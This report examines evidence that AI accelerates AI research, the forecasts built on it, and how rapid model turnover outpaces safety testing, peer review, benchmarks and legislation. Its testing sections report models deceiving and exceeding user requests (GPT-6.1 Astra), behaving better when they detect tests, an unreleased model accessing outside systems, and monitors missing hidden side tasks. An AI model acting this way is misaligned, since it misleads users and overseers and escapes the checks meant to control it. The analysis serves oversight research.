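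His argument uses Greenblatt's formula for labour and computing power. If computing power stays on its old trend, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour. If the company expands both in proportion, doubling each is enough, and computing power accounts for 45% of the gain because its exponent is 0.45. If AI and the extra chips together caused METR's 80%, AI's share would be 0.55 × 0.80, or 44%.

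AI may still have been the reason to buy the chips, so both accounts can be true. The acceleration can continue on existing hardware if AI labour causes most of it, but if it needs a proportional increase in chips, it depends on money and on how fast factories can supply them.

It is also still possible that Anthropic made a one-time gain from training reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suspects. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more at the start, but not its view that AI sustains the current pace. The evidence for the second view is among the material Anthropic removed.

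### What forecasters made of it

The group that had most prominently forecast rapid feedback changed its mind twice in 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, which the group then considered the single most likely year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. That is roughly the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

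Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts back to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows development. They calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what METR's figure of 1.9 implies if AI caused 80% of the increase. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

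| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 |

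These methods agree more closely than independent ones would, because nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. The last method is the most fragile. Its predicted date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

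Other informed forecasters had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computation would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. If METR is right, progress moved much of the way towards that tripling within about a year, though METR measured a different quantity at one company.

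Several constraints could still slow progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected training computation and the human workforce to grow more slowly, which would reduce progress before counting any help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues add that agents may soon exhaust the improvements they are good at finding, as results on the NanoGPT speedrun suggest. Better data may also matter more than better algorithms, and some kinds of data can't be produced much faster. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

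Politics could also slow the loop. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In September, while METR was still investigating his company, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The 2027 forecasts assume no such slowdown.

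## What happens to testing and evaluation when systems are replaced quickly?

If each generation of AI arrives sooner, there is less time to test it before another replaces it. Since GPT-5, models that set a record on Epoch AI's capability index have held it for 44 days on average. Records that beat the previous record by at least three points came about 98 days apart.

Most ways of checking a system take longer than the time before it is replaced. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, found that journals took a median of 137 days to publish an article about language models after receiving it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, put a randomised medical trial at one to two years from design to publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months for safety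 tests of GPT-4 but gave some testers of o3 less than a week.

| Process | Example | Length | Compared with a 44-day record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | o3, some testers | under a week | under 0.2× |
| Safety evaluation | GPT-4 | six months | 4× |
| Peer review and publication | 545 articles on language models | 137 days | 3× |
| Controlled study | METR's developer trial, first data to publication | about five months | 3–4× |
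| Randomised medical trial | typical range | one to two years | 8–17× |
| Law | EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 27× |

Even if a model stays at the frontier for 98 days, only the shortest safety tests can be finished in that time. Later results can still be useful, because an older model still works after another beats it by two points. But the answer to a question about AI can change while researchers are measuring it.

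### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster. The 16 developers in the study had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and were paid $150 an hour. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

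Because AI can inflate the number of lines or finished changes, METR fixed the tasks before the coin flip and compared how long they took:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including how well the developers already knew their code and how often the AI's suggestions were unusable.

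The developers in METR's controlled study mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR published the result in July 2025, about a month after it finished collecting data, which is very fast for a controlled study. Even so, Anthropic had already launched Claude 4 in May.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to AI's real effect.

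Programmers had come to depend on AI, which was a problem for the trial. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants admitted keeping some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. If AI halves the time for three tasks in ten and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15% overall. But if developers keep out half of the tasks it helps with, the measured saving would be only 9%.

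Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably made people choosier too. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task hard to define. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw results suggest, but can't tell by how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) attributes "material acceleration" to recent models. That claim is plausible but relies heavily on interviews and this argument about missing tasks.

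Asking people directly is quicker but less trustworthy. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The trial that found a slowdown was under way in March 2025. It involved different people and measured speed rather than value, but it is still a good reason to discount such estimates.

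### Outdated models in published research

METR's paper was about two months behind Anthropic's latest generation. Medical papers are usually more than a year behind.

| Study | Papers | Age of the newest model tested, at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, cited by Gabashvili | 5,343 medical papers | median 14.2 months |
| Gabashvili, health-related papers | 1,426 | median 14.2 months |
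| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical papers | mean 4 months in early 2023, 18 in mid-2026 |

Much of the delay comes before peer review. In Gabashvili's wider sample, which covers all subjects, the typical model was 299 days old when the journal received the article. Of the 538 articles with usable dates, 92% came out after the developer had released a successor to the model. If journals had published every article on the day it arrived, the share would still have been 74%.

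Randomised trials, usually the strongest medical evidence, tested the oldest models. The median age of their models was 21 months, compared with three months in preprints, which researchers post without peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of model rather than the length of the trials. They found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested a discontinued family of models, and that trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies.

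That comparison is weak. It includes only 22 trials, and a model family that was current when a trial began may have been discontinued by the time the trial ended. The main measure also seems to assume that a study used a recent version of any family still in development, so a slow trial of an early GPT-4 could look almost current. When the researchers assumed the earliest version instead, the average lag across all studies grew twice as fast. Slow trials may therefore matter more than the researchers conclude.

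Researchers also test models that are already behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, in fields from medicine to law. Among papers whose model they could score, the median gap to the best publicly available model at the time of testing was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. However, most of the test dates are estimates, and in the 746 papers that stated the date, the gap was only 3.52 points, or three months. Some researchers test a cheaper version, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one is available.

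Old test results are most misleading when they report a failure. A new model can probably do the tasks its predecessor could, but it may also succeed where its predecessor failed. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. They didn't repeat any of the tests on newer models, so they can't tell how many of those conclusions are now wrong.

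Repeating an old test may be impossible. Half of the randomised trials didn't identify the version they used. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a precise identifier in only seven of 40 hand-picked records. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) compares 5,242 papers with the dates when developers withdrew the models. Azure now plans to retire new OpenAI models after twelve months. If papers keep appearing when their models are 14 months old, a typical reader won't be able to check the result on Azure.

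### How tests wear out

A benchmark can stop being useful because models are too good for it, because its answers were in their training data, or because its questions are faulty. These problems need different remedies, but any of them can make progress appear to stall or jump.

Saturation means that scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. On a test of 500 problems, scores of 97% and 98% differ by five problems. The standard error of a 97% score is

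√(0.97 × 0.03 / 500) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

so the difference could easily be luck. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. The remedy is harder questions, but they may not last long either. METR lengthened its own set of tasks in January 2026, and its progress report for that winter already described the new set as nearly saturated.

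ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, went from almost impossible for AI models to partly solved in eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. The test can therefore still distinguish between strong models when they use the standard setup. But because the two setups produced scores 30 points apart, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which setup was used.

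Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or answers. If a model can solve 60% of problems and has memorized the answers to a random quarter of them, it scores 70% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6). The remedy is to keep the questions private or write new ones after training ends, since harder questions don't help if they also leak.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in public Python projects, suffered from contamination and faulty questions. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to the Chinese version of the post (*为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for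 the slow progress.

Its staff examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. The best models were already close to this score, and a higher one could have meant that a model remembered the expected answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

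People checked SWE-bench Verified before its release to remove faulty problems. But a faulty problem is hard to notice while models also fail many good ones. It becomes easy to notice only when models can solve nearly everything else, and by then the benchmark is near the end of its useful life.

### Time for safety testing

Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, the clearest documented cut in testing time. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may well be true, but some problems take people a long time to find. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

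Tests can still stop a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of staying within authorised limits and reporting its own actions.

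Fast turnover probably made it easier for OpenAI to cancel the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had released Astra by mid-November, so the cancellation set it back a few weeks. When its flagships were more than two years apart, dropping one would have caused a much longer delay.

Frequent releases also give a laboratory more chances to pass a test by luck. If five unsafe versions of a model each have a 10% chance of passing, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. A laboratory can guard against this by keeping some tests hidden from its developers and by finding out why a version failed before training another.

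### Can testing keep up?

Automated evaluation is the most obvious way to keep up with rapid replacement, since a computer can run a finished test on a new model overnight. It does less to shorten the time needed to design a study and write it up. In Gabashvili's data, the median age of models at submission or preprint posting was 261 days when computers had scored them and 314.5 days when people had. The difference was indistinguishable from noise after adjustment, but she could classify only 40% of the studies, so an effect may still exist.

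Another weakness of automated safety tests is that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do, according to METR. METR is considering highly realistic simulations to get around this, but doubts whether they will be feasible.

Researchers can also design tests that carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI could tell that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor because it had given both the same evaluations. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that medical trials could treat the model as a replaceable part or specify in advance that they will use the newest one. A hospital would then learn whether a way of working with AI helps patients, though not how much each model contributed. Capability tests carry over less well because models eventually score near the maximum.

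Developers can also assess systems continuously instead of once before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. Testing only before release would miss much of the risk, because staff use models internally first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes alignment tests for internal use. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

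Events in the summer before GPT-6.1 offer some evidence that this can work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. In the meantime, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But the new controls came too late to prevent an unreleased model from accessing outside systems during internal testing.

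When models are replaced, their monitors have to be replaced too. METR had one model watch another for hidden side tasks, and the monitor's accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. A monitor that is good enough for one generation of models may therefore miss hidden side tasks in the next.

### Can the law keep up?

Laws take longer than any of these tests. Legislators usually act after they have seen a problem, then negotiate, and companies and regulators need time to prepare. By then the technology may have changed. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 without separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators added rules for these models during the negotiations. Those rules took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

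The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. At one major release every 35 days, OpenAI would launch about 16 models in that time. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers before July 2028.

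A law can be written to cover future models, however. Evaluators inside a company could test whatever it was building when they arrived, so an 18-month delay would mean 18 months without that oversight but wouldn't make the law obsolete. Fixed thresholds become outdated sooner. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but algorithmic progress makes models below that limit more capable every year. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

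Governments can also act without legislation. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer. A government can make such a request within days, but the request depends on the company's cooperation and doesn't bind its competitors.
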